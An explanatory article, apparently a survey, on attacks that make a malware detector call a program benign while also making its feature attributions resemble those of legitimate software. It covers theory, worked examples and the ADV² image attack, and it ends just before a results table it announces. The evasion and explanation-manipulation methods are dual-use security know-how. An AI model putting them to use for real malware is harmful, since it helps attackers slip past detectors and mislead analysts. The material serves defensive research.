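# Attacks that change both a malware detector's verdict and its explanation

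## Malware detectors, attribution explanations and the joint attack

Malware is software built to do harm. A malware detector is a model that scores a program and flags it as malware when the score passes a threshold. Many detectors learn their scoring rule from hundreds of thousands of labelled programs, and the resulting rule is too complex for a person to read. Developers therefore pair the detector with an explainer, which gives each input feature a signed share of the score. The set of shares is called an attribution. When a program is flagged, an analyst can use the attribution to judge whether the score was based on something suspicious or on a spurious pattern in the detector's training data.

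An attacker can target both a malware detector's verdict and its explanation. In plain evasion, the attacker alters a malicious program until the detector calls it benign, regardless of what the explanation shows. In a joint attack, the attribution must also look like that of goodware (legitimate software). *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) covered over 50 papers on attacks against explanations, defences, and related attacks against fairness metrics. For malware, the open questions are how much harder the joint attack is than plain evasion, and whether anyone can carry it out on a program that still runs.

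### From executable file to score

Windows programs come as Portable Executable (PE) files. *A Unified Evaluation of Learning-Based Similarity Techniques for Malware Detection* (2026) describes these files as containing headers, sections and metadata such as imports, resources and relocation information. Windows uses the headers to load the program. The sections hold its code and data, and the imports list the functions it uses from system libraries. *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (Raff, Barker and colleagues, 2017) notes that only an old MS-DOS header has a fixed place. That header ends in a pointer to the PE header, which points to everything else, so the contents can be in almost any order without changing what the program does. The same byte value can belong to a machine instruction, a piece of text or an icon, depending on its surroundings.

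A static detector examines a file without running it. Dynamic analysis runs the program in an instrumented environment and records what it does. This takes a lot of computing, and some malware can detect the environment and change its behaviour.

Some static detectors read engineered features, quantities that experts chose in advance. The standard set comes from Hyrum Anderson and Phil Roth's *EMBER* (2018), a dataset that draws on 1.1 million PE files. According to *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026), its features include file size, counts of imports and exports, flags for a signature or a debug section, and statistics on readable strings, such as how many look like web addresses. In *EMBER2024* (2025), Joyce, Zak and colleagues extended the set to represent each file as a list of 2,568 numbers. They trained gradient-boosted decision trees on these lists,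 building small trees over 500 rounds and adding up their outputs to get one score. With the threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate, the detector caught 94.48% of the malware in their test set.

That figure describes ordinary malware. The same team also tested the detector on 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product on the scanning service VirusTotal had at first missed. The area under its precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.9971 on the ordinary test to 0.5722. Part of the drop occurred because malware made up half of the ordinary test and only about 2% of this one. But the area under the ROC curve, which does not depend on that proportion, also fell, from 0.9969 to 0.9542. Presumably nobody had tuned these files against this detector, so some malware evades it even without a deliberate attack on the model.

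Other static detectors read a file's raw bytes instead of chosen features. MalConv, introduced by Raff and colleagues, turns each byte into a short list of learned numbers (eight, according to *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018)). It applies 128 filters to the file in 500-byte windows, keeps each filter's strongest response anywhere in the file, and uses these responses to compute the probability that the file is malware. It classifies the file as malware if that probability is at least 0.5. The input can be up to two million bytes long. In the original EMBER comparison, the decision trees outperformed MalConv with default settings. *Bytes to Threats* (2026) recounts how raw-byte detectors have since moved from convolutional networks to Transformers, the architecture behind language models.

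The choice of input also determines what an explanation can look like. An attribution over engineered features identifies properties of the file, while one over raw bytes marks stretches of the file that the analyst still has to interpret. Either kind might expose a detector that reaches correct verdicts for the wrong reasons. Raff and colleagues describe a model that learned "from Microsoft" instead of "benign" because the goodware in its training data came from a clean Windows installation. Testing on programs from another source revealed this. In principle, an attribution should let an analyst notice the problem from a single verdict.

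### How an attribution divides the credit

Formally, an attribution method takes a detector *f* and one program, described by features *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and returns one number per feature. A toy detector with three features shows what the numbers mean. Let *a* be 1 if the file has a section that looks encrypted, *b* be 1 if it imports a function for writing into another program's memory, and *c* be 1 if it carries a valid signature. The score is

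*f* = 0.2 + 0.1*a* + 0.3*b* + 0.4*ab* − 0.2*c*

and anything from 0.5 up counts as malware. A file with none of these traits scores 0.2 and serves as the reference input. A program with all three scores 0.8, so the attribution has a difference of 0.6 to account for. One sensible division gives *a* a share of +0.3, *b* +0.5 and *c* −0.2. The awkward part is the term 0.4*ab*, which appears only when both traits are present. This division splits it evenly, and much of the disagreement between explainers is about terms of that sort.

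The simplest explainer uses gradients, which measure how steeply the score would rise if each feature increased slightly from its present value. This requires treating the features as numbers that can take values between 0 and 1. In the toy detector, the slopes are 0.5, 0.7 and −0.2. They add up to 1.0, more than the 0.6 in question, because *a* and *b* each get full credit for the term they share.

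Integrated gradients avoid the double counting. The method starts at the reference input *x*′, moves in a straight line to the program *x*, and averages the slopes along the way:

share of feature *i* = (*xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*xᵢ* (*x*′ + *t*(*x* − *x*′)) d*t*

On the toy detector, the slope for *a* rises from 0.1 to 0.5 during the walk, so *a* receives 0.3. The slope for *b* rises from 0.3 to 0.7, so *b* receives 0.5.

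SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time. Adding feature *a* raises the score by 0.1 if it comes before *b* and by 0.5 if it comes after, so its Shapley value is again 0.3. The two methods agree in this example but often disagree on real detectors. The full calculation is infeasible with thousands of features, so SHAP approximates it by creating variants of the program's feature list, scoring them with the detector and fitting a linear model to the results.

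LIME also fits a linear model to the scores of such variants and takes the shares from the model's coefficients. *SoK* (Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues, 2022) explains that LIME gives the most weight to variants closest to the original program, while SHAP uses the weights that the Shapley formula requires. In the toy case, *a*'s share under LIME would be between 0.3 and 0.5, depending on how strongly LIME favours close variants.

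An attribution method satisfies completeness if its shares add up to the program's score minus the score of the reference input. Completeness does not determine how that total is divided among the features. Integrated gradients and exact Shapley values satisfy it (SHAP usually uses an average over many background programs as its reference). Plain gradients and LIME generally do not.

The choice of explainer depends on the detector. An EMBER-style detector uses a set of decision trees, whose score changes in steps. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so the detector needs a method such as SHAP or LIME, which only has to query the model. A raw-byte network has gradients, but only with respect to each byte's embedding, the learned numbers that represent it. The explainer has to sum the attributions of those numbers to get one value per byte.

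Explanations also vary between explainers. Bhusal and colleagues ran nine explainers on three security tasks, including malware prediction, and found large differences in which features each one singled out. Methods that pass the decision back through the network, such as integrated gradients, identified the features behind a prediction better than LIME and SHAP did. "The explanation" therefore means the output of one explainer with one choice of reference, and a joint attack that works on that output does not necessarily work on a different explainer.

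### Altering a vector and altering a program

Researchers study evasion in feature space, where they alter the numerical vector that the detector reads, and in problem space, where they alter the program file, which must still run and behave as before. The way researchers share data makes it easy to underrate the gap between the two. As with the earlier EMBER datasets, Joyce and colleagues could not release the program files, so they published feature vectors, labels and hashes, along with code that lets people with access to VirusTotal download the originals. Anyone can change a few entries in a published vector and see the detector's score fall.

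The new vector may not correspond to any working program. Its entries depend on one another, since changing a file's contents tends to shift both its byte statistics and its entropy (a measure of how random the bytes look), and perhaps its size. Some entries come from hashing, which maps many possible values to a few slots, so the original values can't be recovered from them. An attack that succeeds in feature space therefore shows a weakness in the model. To show that it also works with actual malware, someone has to produce the file and check that it still behaves as it did before.

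The attacker's access also matters. In a white-box setting, the attacker knows the internals of the detector and the explainer and can compute how any change would affect both. In a black-box setting, the attacker sees only outputs, which are verdicts and perhaps scores or attributions. The explainability literature also uses "white-box" in a second sense. *SoK*, by Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022), uses it for a model that a person can read, such as a small decision tree. "SoK" stands for "systematisation of knowledge", the security field's label for a survey, and the paper by Bhusal and colleagues carries it too.

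### Four cases, and who is looking

An adversarial example is usually defined as an input altered to change a model's answer, with an alteration too small for a person looking only at the input to notice. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, also consider cases where the person sees the model's verdict and can overrule it if there is time. If the person reads the explanation as well, they will expect it to fit the verdict, so the attacker has to supply an explanation that does.

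This has to be adjusted for executables, because people can't recognise malware by looking at its bytes. The attack must preserve the program's behaviour, which guarantees that the altered file is still malware, just as keeping changes invisible guarantees that an altered image still shows the same thing. An attack on a malicious program that the detector correctly flags, with a sensible attribution, has four possible results.

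| Verdict | Attribution | Type of attack | Label in Vadillo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still malware | Unchanged | None, or a failed attempt | none |
| Still malware | Changed | Explanation-only attack | A.1 |
| Now benign | Still fits malware | Plain evasion that leaves a contradiction for anyone who looks | A.3 |
| Now benign | Changed | Joint attack if the attribution resembles that of goodware; otherwise plain evasion with an odd explanation | A.2.1 if it fits the verdict, A.2.2 if not |

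Plain evasion covers both of the lower rows because by definition it ignores the explanation. In the toy detector, removing the malicious program's encrypted-looking section lowers its score from 0.8 to 0.3 and changes the verdict to benign. But the attribution still shows +0.3 for the import that writes into other programs' memory, which outweighs the −0.2 for the signature. A signed goodware file with neither suspicious trait would show only the −0.2. To count as a joint attack, the altered program would have to match that pattern as well. This target is specific to malware, whereas ADV², the best-known joint attack on image classifiers, can change the verdict while leaving the explanation unchanged.

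An explanation-only attack could help a malware author even though the detector still catches the program. Analysts use attributions to identify false alarms, so they could dismiss a true alarm if the attribution points to something harmless.

Which of the four an attacker needs depends on the setting, and Vadillo and colleagues describe eight settings. If nobody can intervene before the decision takes effect, only the verdict matters and plain evasion is enough. If a person checks the decision, the attacker's needs depend on that person's expertise. An untrained user will accept nearly any explanation. A user with moderate expertise will accept only one that is consistent with the input or the predicted class, and an expert will be fooled only in cases that are ambiguous to begin with.

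Vadillo and colleagues place malware classification among the examples for untrained users because the decision criteria are secret or unknown. That suits a person who dismisses an antivirus warning. It seems wrong for a malware analyst, who knows what a suspicious import looks like and belongs with the more expert users. For those users, a benign verdict needs a fitting attribution, though whether analysts ever open the explanation of a benign verdict is an empirical question. The framework is also purely conceptual, and Vadillo and colleagues did not test whether people with these levels of expertise accept the explanations.

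### The explanation as target and as guide

Nadeem and colleagues reviewed more than 300 papers on explainable machine learning in security and drew from the robustness research three weaknesses of explainers that are applied to a finished model. Small changes to an input can drastically change both the prediction and the explanation. An attacker can also change the prediction without changing the explanation, or the explanation without changing the prediction. They concluded that malware authors could evade detection and keep the attribution from showing which features they used to do it.

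This warning is reasonable, but it is an inference. The main experiments that Nadeem and colleagues describe at this point in their survey used images. For example, Dombrowski and co-workers gained complete control over an image's explanation by adding a perturbation that nobody could see. A pixel's shade can change slightly without changing what the picture shows, but programs offer much less of that freedom, and the survey cites no experiment in which someone masked an evasion in malware.

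Explainers have faults even when nobody attacks them. When Adebayo and co-workers reset a neural network's weights to random values, some gradient-based methods still produced explanations that drew on the input and had little to do with what the model had learned. Alvarez-Melis and a co-author measured how much explanations vary between neighbouring inputs and found gradient-based ones about four times smoother than LIME's. Nadeem and colleagues take this as a sign that gradient-based explanations are more robust. But an explanation that is stable under small random changes can still shift under a change chosen by an attacker, so the figure is only weak evidence about joint attacks.

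The masking that Nadeem and colleagues mean is also narrower than the joint attack, because it requires the attribution to be wrong about the detector. A joint attack can succeed even when the attribution is accurate. If the malicious program in the toy example lost both suspicious traits and did its damage in a way that none of the three features captures, the detector would score it like goodware, and the explainer would accurately report the same shares as for goodware. A more robust explainer would not help, because the fault would lie in what the detector measures.

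In either version the attacker treats the explanation as a target. A common way to write this down is to search for an altered program that makes the following sum small, subject to the program keeping its behaviour:

(penalty for a malware verdict) + λ × (distance between the program's attribution and a goodware attribution)

The weight λ sets how much the attacker cares about the explanation. With λ at zero, what remains is plain evasion.

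Attackers can also use explanations to guide an attack, which the literature often conflates with attacking the explanations themselves. Nadeem and colleagues treat this separately, as offensive use. In one of their examples, Demetrio and co-workers applied integrated gradients to a detector of malicious executables to see which fields of the file carried the most weight. From that, they identified a few header bytes that were enough to evade the detector when changed. In another, Severi and co-workers used SHAP to decide which features to poison in a malware detector's training data, and succeeded up to three times as often as a greedy method that didn't use explanations. Neither attack aimed to control what an analyst would see afterwards.

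Explanation-guided evasion uses attributions to choose where to edit, but its only aim is to change the verdict, so it would work exactly as before if the defender switched the explainer off. A joint attack also tries to change the attribution, and that part of its effort would be wasted. An attacker can do both at once, using attributions to choose edits while also steering the attribution that the analyst will see. But a study of explanation-guided evasion, however high its success rate, is evidence about the detector and doesn't show whether anyone can make the explanation look like goodware's.

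## What theory says about changing the verdict and the explanation together

Some theoretical results about how hard the joint attack is follow from the definitions and hold for every detector. The others depend on the explainer and on the criterion for judging that an attribution looks like goodware.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

Let *z* be the malicious program, *f*(*z*) its score and *g*(*z*) its attribution, which papers on images call a map. Let *T*(*z*) be the set of all programs that behave as *z* does. The attacker looks for the program *z*′ in *T*(*z*) with the smallest value of

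prediction loss of *f*(*z*′) + λ × explanation loss of *g*(*z*′)

These are the verdict penalty and the attribution distance introduced earlier, with the same weight λ, but other tests of resemblance to goodware can replace the distance.

This objective adapts to programs the one that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) defined for ADV² in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*. They began with a stricter problem, which was to find the smallest change to an image that makes the classifier output a chosen class and the explainer output a chosen map. Because both conditions are highly non-linear in a neural network, they instead minimized the sum of two losses, with a cap on the size of the change. The prediction loss is the negative logarithm of the chosen class's probability, and the explanation loss is the squared Euclidean distance to the chosen map. For malware, the set *T*(*z*) replaces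 the cap. It is much harder to work with, because nobody can list its members or move smoothly from one to the next.

A small sum doesn't guarantee that both halves of the attack worked. If λ is large, the program with the smallest sum may have an excellent map and still trigger the detector. Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, handled this in two steps for images. Their prediction loss stops falling once the wrong class leads by a small margin, so the search gains nothing by pushing the verdict further. They then shift as much weight to the explanation as they can without making the attack fail.

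### Why the joint attack is never cheaper

Take every program in *T*(*z*) that the detector scores as benign and call this set *E*. These are the solutions of plain evasion. A joint attack needs a member of *E* whose map also passes some test of resemblance to goodware. Call the set of those programs *J*. Every member of *J* is also in *E*, so

least cost over *J* ≥ least cost over *E*

The inequality holds for any measure of effort, such as edits, added bytes or hours of work, as long as both attacks use the same measure. If *J* is empty, plain evasion is possible but the joint attack is not. Zhang and colleagues similarly note that the search space of ADV² is no larger than that of the plain attack it builds on.

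The argument does not establish the size of the gap, which is zero if one of the lowest-effort evasions happens to have a goodware-like map. It also concerns the best possible attacks, whereas an experiment records what a search found in the time it had. A joint search can succeed as often as a plain one when suitable programs are plentiful, and it might even find a program that takes less effort than any the plain search found. Equal success rates in an experiment are therefore compatible with the inequality and would suggest that *J* is large.

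There is a little theory on when plain evasion falls outside *J*. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) considers a plain attack that slightly changes every point of a time series at once. Under an assumption about curvature, it derives a lower bound on how much attribution ends up outside the stretch of the series that originally mattered. An attacker who ignores the explanation would then tend to change it. Time series are smoother than programs, though, so I would not apply the bound to malware.

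### What counts as looking like goodware

The size of *J* depends on the test of resemblance. The simplest test is the distance to the map of one goodware program, which corresponds to the target map in ADV². This gives the attacker a definite target and lets them choose the program, sensibly one that already shares many features with the malware. One fixed program is a poor standard for a defender, since two legitimate programs, such as a text editor and a printer driver, may have very different maps. The distance to the nearest of many goodware maps would be fairer.

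Averaging the maps of many goodware programs removes the dependence on one program, but the average may not resemble the map of any real program. Suppose half of all goodware gets its benign score from a valid signature, which contributes −4, and the other half from an ordinary set of imports, which also contributes −4, and no program has both. The average map then has −2 for each feature. Every goodware map is at distance 4 from this average, measured as the sum of absolute differences. A doctored malware file with −2 on both features is at distance 0, though an analyst would never have seen a map like it.

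A classifier trained on maps can learn to accept both kinds of goodware and reject the mixture. The explanation loss is then that classifier's malware score. This looks like the best of the available tests, but it can fail if the explainer satisfies completeness, which means that the shares in a map add up to the detector's score minus a constant. A classifier trained only on maps of ordinary malware and ordinary goodware can then separate them by adding up the shares, which repeats the detector's verdict. Every attack that changes only the verdict would pass, and changing the explanation as well would seem to take no extra effort. To avoid this, the defender has to include maps of evasive malware in the training data or rescale the maps so that their totals don't reveal the detector's score. Even then, an attacker can try to evade the map classifier too, possibly with a map that no goodware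 has.

### What completeness implies

Completeness also leads to the one firm lower bound in this area. Let *x* and *y* be two programs whose maps use the same reference input *r*. Completeness gives

sum of the shares of *x* = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*r*)

sum of the shares of *y* = *f*(*y*) − *f*(*r*)

Subtracting one line from the other removes *f*(*r*), so the differences between the two maps, feature by feature, add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*). Some of those differences may be positive and others negative, and they partly cancel in the sum. Their absolute values can't cancel. The total of the absolute differences is called the L1 distance, and therefore

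L1 distance between the maps ≥ |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)|

The proof doesn't depend on how the explainer divides the credit, so it covers both integrated gradients and exact Shapley values. It does require a common reference, because the scores of two different references don't cancel, and the bound can then shrink by up to the difference between those scores.

The bound depends heavily on the choice of distance. EMBER2024's vectors have 2,568 entries. If two programs differ in score by 7, their maps must be at least 7 apart in L1 distance, but if that difference is spread evenly over all the entries, the Euclidean distance is only about 0.14. Rescaling removes the bound altogether, because a map and a copy with every share halved become identical once each is scaled to a total of one. An analyst who sees only a ranking of the top ten features would also miss this change, since halving every share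 leaves the ranking the same. If the explainer divides up a probability instead of a raw score, the bound can never exceed 1.

Boopathy and colleagues proved a version of the bound for classifiers with many classes, which have one score and one map for each class. Earlier work, including that of Zhang and colleagues, had found that hiding an attack from the explainer was hardly more difficult than the attack itself. Boopathy and colleagues attributed this to comparing maps for only one class, since an attacker can raise the wrong class's score while leaving the true class's score and map almost unchanged. So they measured the L1 distance between the maps before and after the attack for both the true class and the wrong class, and averaged the two. They proved that for any successful attack this average is at least half the difference between the true class's score and the wrong class's score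 on the original image, however much the attacker changes the pixels.

The bound was fairly tight. On a small network for handwritten digits, the median distance was 9.82 and the median bound was 8.11. For small colour photographs, they were 4.36 and 3.54. A malware detector with one score has no second class whose score could change the verdict, so the verdict can't change unless that one score does.

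Zhang and colleagues' proposition is weaker than it first appears. They wanted to relate the change in score to the distance between the original and altered maps under integrated gradients. That distance was hard to handle directly, so they replaced it with the map of the altered input computed with the original input as its reference. By completeness, the shares in this substitute map add up to the change in score, so their absolute values add up to at least the size of that change. This is correct, but an analyst would compare the original and altered maps, not look at the substitute. Suppose the score is the product *ab*, and the input changes from *a* = 1, *b* = 0 to *a* = 0, *b* = 1. With zero as the reference, both maps are zero everywhere and the analyst sees no change, yet the substitute map has shares of −½ and +½, an L1 size of 1. The derivation from a common reference avoids the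 substitution and gives the same inequality for the maps people see.

Zhang and colleagues add two caveats. The first, which seems right, is that the conflict may not stop an attacker, because the change in score they need can be much smaller than the change in the map that an observer tolerates. The second is that an attacker could avoid the conflict by using methods that rely less on gradients. Such methods might make the search easier, but the inequality holds for any altered input, however the attacker found it.

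How much the bound protects a malware detector depends on which map the attacker wants. If the attacker must keep the original map, as in the usual image attack, the score has to fall from above the threshold to below it, and the maps must differ by at least that drop, which is large when the detector is confident. If the attacker instead wants to copy a goodware map, the bound becomes the difference between the altered program's score and the goodware program's score, which the attacker can reduce to zero by matching the two. A malware author has no reason to keep a map that shows malware, so the result of Boopathy and colleagues, though encouraging for image classifiers, offers little protection here.

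Most attacks in the wider literature have other goals. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* describes ten common attacks, only two of which change the prediction. Both require a backdoor, a trigger that the attacker plants in the model during training. The "full disguise" attack changes the prediction but not the explanation, which is the combination that the bound restricts. The "red-herring" attack changes both, which is closer to what a malware author would want, although they would want to do it without tampering with the detector.

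### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A detector computes

score = 3*A* + 2*B* + *C* − 2*D* − *E*

and flags a program as malware if the score is 0 or more. *A* to *D* are traits that a program has (1) or lacks (0), and *E* counts how many of six harmless traits it has. The malware starts with *A*, *B* and *C* and scores 6. It can't work without *A*. It can work without *B*, but replacing what *B* does costs 5. Every other unit change costs 1, whether that means dropping *C*, adding *D* or raising *E* by one.

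With an all-zero reference, each feature's share is its weight times its value. The attacker wants to imitate a goodware program that has *D* and one unit of *E*. That program's map is (0, 0, 0, −2, −1) and its score is −3. The table gives L1 distances to that map.

| Program | Map (*A*, *B*, *C*, *D*, *E*) | Score | Cost | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original malware | (3, 2, 1, 0, 0) | 6 | 0 | 9 |
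| Add *D*, raise *E* to 5 | (3, 2, 1, −2, −5) | −1 | 6 | 10 |
| Drop *C*, add *D*, raise *E* to 4 | (3, 2, 0, −2, −4) | −1 | 6 | 8 |
| Drop *B* and *C*, add *D*, raise *E* to 2 | (3, 0, 0, −2, −2) | −1 | 9 | 4 |

Plain evasion has a cost of 6 and can be done in two ways. Both leave the shares of *A* and *B* visible and add harmless traits until these outweigh them. One of the two ends up further from the goodware map than the untouched malware was. Getting closer than 8 to that map requires removing *B*, which raises the total cost by half, to 9.

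No program scored as benign comes closer to the goodware than a distance of 4. The attacker cannot change the share of *A*, which is 3 where the goodware has 0, so it always adds 3 to the distance. For the score to be negative, the other four shares must add up to −4 or less. Those of the goodware add up to −3, so these four shares add at least 1 more. One program reaches a distance of 3, with *B* and *C* removed, *D* added and *E* at 1, but it scores exactly 0 and the detector still flags it.

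Suppose the attacker chooses, among the programs scored benign, the one that minimises cost plus λ times distance. Plain evasion totals 6 + 8λ and the closest map totals 9 + 4λ, so the attacker chooses plain evasion when λ is below 0.75 and the closest map when λ is above it.

The maps of all three altered programs are exactly 7 away from the original map. This is the smallest distance the completeness bound allows when the score falls from 6 to −1, so an attacker trying to keep the original map could do no better. The bound requires a distance of only 2 from the goodware map. Raising *E* to 4 in the last program would match the goodware score of −3 and reduce this minimum to 0, but the actual distance would grow from 4 to 6. The attacker can't match the goodware map because trait *A* is fixed.

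Drebin, an Android malware detector studied by Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020) in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, is a detector of this kind. It adds up the weights of the features present in an app and flags the app if the total is 0 or more. It has over a million yes-or-no features, and its built-in explanation lists those with the largest weights. Melis and colleagues formulate plain evasion as minimising the score while limiting how many features may change. They let the attacker add features but not remove them, because removal can easily break the malware.

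Being limited to additions hardly matters for plain evasion in the example, where adding *D* and five units of *E* is among the smallest changes that work. But it defeats the joint attack. The smallest distance for a program scored benign is then 10, which is larger than if the attacker changed nothing. The same holds for any linear detector to the extent that the malicious shares stay unchanged, because additions can outweigh those shares but can't shrink them.

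A detector is less rigid when its features interact. Adding the term −2*AD* to the score makes *D* count for more when *A* is present. Shapley values split the term equally between the two features, so when both are present, *A*'s share falls from 3 to 2 and *D*'s from −2 to −3. The goodware program lacks *A*, so its map stays the same. The closest benign-scored program now drops *B* and *C*, adds *D* and has a single unit of *E*. Its map is (2, 0, 0, −3, −1), its score is −2, and its distance is 3 instead of 4.

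The improvement comes from the lower score, which makes the second unit of *E* unnecessary. The shares don't contribute, because *A* has moved one unit nearer to goodware but *D* has overshot by one, and the two changes cancel. Reaching this map now takes 8 units of effort, down from 9. But a detector that is easier to fool can have a larger gap between the two attacks. Here the interaction also reduces the effort of plain evasion from 6 to 4, so reaching the closest map now takes twice as much effort as plain evasion, up from one and a half times as much.

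### Curvature

In the example with the interaction, the share of *A* changed although *A* itself did not. Neural networks allow far more of this kind of change. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) shows the extent of the effect on images and explains its cause geometrically.

Their attack changes only the explanation. It minimises the squared distance to a target map plus a weighted squared change in the network's output. This objective has the same form as the joint one, except that its prediction term holds the verdict in place. They tested the attack on 100 images for each of six explainers, including integrated gradients, and took each target map from an unrelated image. Every altered image kept its classification and had a map close to the target, and the median change in the output was on the order of 0.001. *eXIAA* (2025),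 a more recent attack on image explanations, reports larger changes, with average shifts in confidence below 5% except at its strongest settings, where they passed 10%.

The account is easiest to follow on a hillside, with height standing for the score. A gradient explainer reports the direction of steepest climb, which is always at right angles to the contour line. Someone who walks along the contour stays at the same height. If the contour is straight, the uphill direction stays the same too. Where the contour bends sharply, the uphill direction swings round within a few steps. With thousands of features, the contour becomes a surface of equal score, and quantities called principal curvatures describe how sharply it bends in each direction. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that, for two points on such a surface,

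change in the gradient's direction ≤ largest curvature × length of the shortest path along the surface

The theorem assumes a smooth network whose gradient never gets too close to zero. It also uses distance along a surface that can be folded, so two nearly identical inputs may be far apart by this measure and have very different explanations.

Many networks are not smooth because they consist of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Their surfaces of equal score are made of flat pieces joined at kinks, where the curvature is infinite. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes this algebraically. The score is piecewise linear, so the gradient is piecewise constant and jumps at each boundary. The paper also says the resulting change in the attribution grows without limit. That can't be true of the gradient in any one ReLU network,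 because the network has finitely many pieces and therefore finitely many gradients, but the jumps can be large.

A score equal to the larger of two features, *u* and *v*, shows such a jump. The gradient assigns everything to *u* at (*u*, *v*) = (1, 0.999) and everything to *v* at (0.999, 1), although the score is 1 at both points. Integrated gradients starting from zero also jump, from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Completeness holds at both points, yet the maps are at distance 2 when the bound only requires 0.

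Exact Shapley values barely change in this case, from (0.5005, 0.4995) to (0.4995, 0.5005). They are averages of differences between scores, so they can't change sharply unless some score does. The curvature account therefore explains little about SHAP on a network with a continuous score. It also doesn't apply to EMBER-style decision trees, which have no useful gradient. Among malware detectors, it best fits raw-byte networks with gradient-based explainers.

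The theorem sets an upper limit on how much an explanation can change. Low curvature therefore protects an explanation, but high curvature alone doesn't prove that an attacker can produce a particular map. Dombrowski and colleagues rely on experiments to show that. To test whether curvature was the cause, they also replaced each ReLU with a smooth approximation. Its parameter β controls how sharply it bends, and the theorem's limit is proportional to β. Computing explanations on a copy of the network with a low β, while leaving the classifier itself unchanged, restored the original maps. Attacks aimed directly at the smoothed explainer were also less effective. These results are convincing evidence that curvature makes explanations vulnerable, at least for images.

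*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) suggests why a trained network leaves so much room for manipulation. Real data usually occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible inputs. A function defined on that surface can be extended to the whole space with any slopes at right angles to the surface. The paper uses this freedom to retrain a model so that its explanations mislead. A malware author normally can't retrain the detector, but ordinary training fits the score only where there are data, so the slopes leading away from the data are probably somewhat arbitrary even in a detector that hasn't been tampered with. A gradient explainer includes those slopes in its explanation.

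These results suggest that a joint attack could work in two stages, first crossing into the benign region and then moving along a surface of equal score until the explanation map looks right. ADV² does roughly this, starting with a plain attack and adding the explanation term later. Completeness fixes the total of the shares at the end of the first stage, and curvature affects how freely the attacker can redistribute them in the second. With images, the second stage consists of hundreds of tiny steps in whatever direction helps. An attacker can't change a program's imports in such small steps, because the program either imports a function or doesn't.

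## Experiments on images, where the joint attack was first shown

Researchers first attacked explanations on image classifiers, and the early attacks did not change the verdict. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* credits the first one to Ghorbani and co-workers, who altered an image step by step to change its explanation map while keeping the predicted class the same. In ADV², first posted in 2018, Zhang and colleagues instead changed the class and kept the map the same. They wanted to test the belief that a person who sees the map will notice an attack. That belief was reasonable because an ordinary attack tends to leave a map that looks wrong for the image.

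### Four explainers, four versions of the attack

ADV² builds on projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard way of attacking image classifiers. At each step, PGD computes which direction to shift each pixel to lower the prediction loss, shifts them all by a small fixed amount, and pulls back any pixel that has moved past the cap. ADV² takes the same kind of step but adds the explanation loss to the prediction loss. The attacker therefore needs to know how the map responds to a small change in each pixel, which is easier to work out for some explainers than for others.

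GRAD, the plain gradient explainer, is awkward to attack because its map is itself a gradient, so the attacker needs second derivatives to see how the map responds to a pixel. A ReLU network's gradient is piecewise constant, so the second derivative is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it doesn't exist. (This is strictly true only of the raw class scores, since converting them to probabilities adds a little curvature.) A search that relies on second derivatives therefore has almost no information about nearby jumps that would change the map.

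Zhang and colleagues restored the signal by replacing the slope of each ReLU unit in the attacker's calculation. The true slope is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. Their replacement, with τ = 0.0001, is

*h*(*z*) = 1 + *z*/√(*z*² + τ) for *z* < 0

*h*(*z*) = *z*/√(*z*² + τ) for *z* ≥ 0

At *z* = 0.1 this gives 0.995, very close to the true value of 1. But *h* is still rising there, at a rate of about 0.1, whereas the true slope is constant. That small rise is enough to guide the search. Using *h* doesn't change the classifier or the map that the defender sees. The attacker's smoothing is similar to what Dombrowski and colleagues used to protect explanations.

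A second flat spot appears when the classifier becomes completely certain of the wrong class, because changing the pixels then no longer changes the prediction loss. The fix was to set the target slightly below full certainty.

The general method works unchanged on class activation mapping (CAM), which adds up the outputs of the network's last convolutional layer, weighting each by how much it counts towards the class. This is an ordinary forward calculation with usable gradients. RTS, which trains a second network to draw the map in a single pass, also has usable gradients, but attacks on its final output often failed. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a term to the attack's objective that pulls the features RTS extracts from the image towards the attacker's chosen class.

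MASK required the largest change. It has no formula for the map. For each image it runs its own search for a small region that, when replaced with noise, makes the class's probability collapse. Any change to the image gives MASK a new problem to solve, so the attacker faces one optimisation inside another:

choose *x* to minimise: prediction loss of *x* + λ × distance between *m*(*x*) and the target map,

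where *m*(*x*) is the map that MASK's own search finds for *x*

The attack keeps a running estimate of the map, because solving the inner problem from scratch after every change to the image would take far too long. In each round, it improves the estimate by a few steps, then changes the image while allowing for how MASK's next step would shift the map. The estimate drifts from MASK's real output, so the attack replaces it with that output every 50 rounds.

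All versions benefit from a warm start, running ordinary PGD for a fixed number of steps, such as 400, before adding the explanation loss. PGD quickly finds images that the classifier gets wrong, and the attack can then search among them for one with the right map. Searching for a wrong classification and the right map together from the beginning was often inefficient.

### Results on ImageNet

The main tests used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169, each about 77% to 78% accurate. For each network, Zhang and colleagues drew 1,000 validation images that it classified correctly. The attacker had white-box access to the network and the explainer, and could change each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, by at most 0.031, or about 8 of the usual 256 brightness levels. The attack had to make the network assign each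 image to a randomly chosen class, which is harder than causing just any mistake, while keeping the explanation map close to the original.

PGD changed the verdict on every image. The table gives the results for ADV², with ResNet first and DenseNet second. Map distance is the average absolute difference per pixel from the original map.
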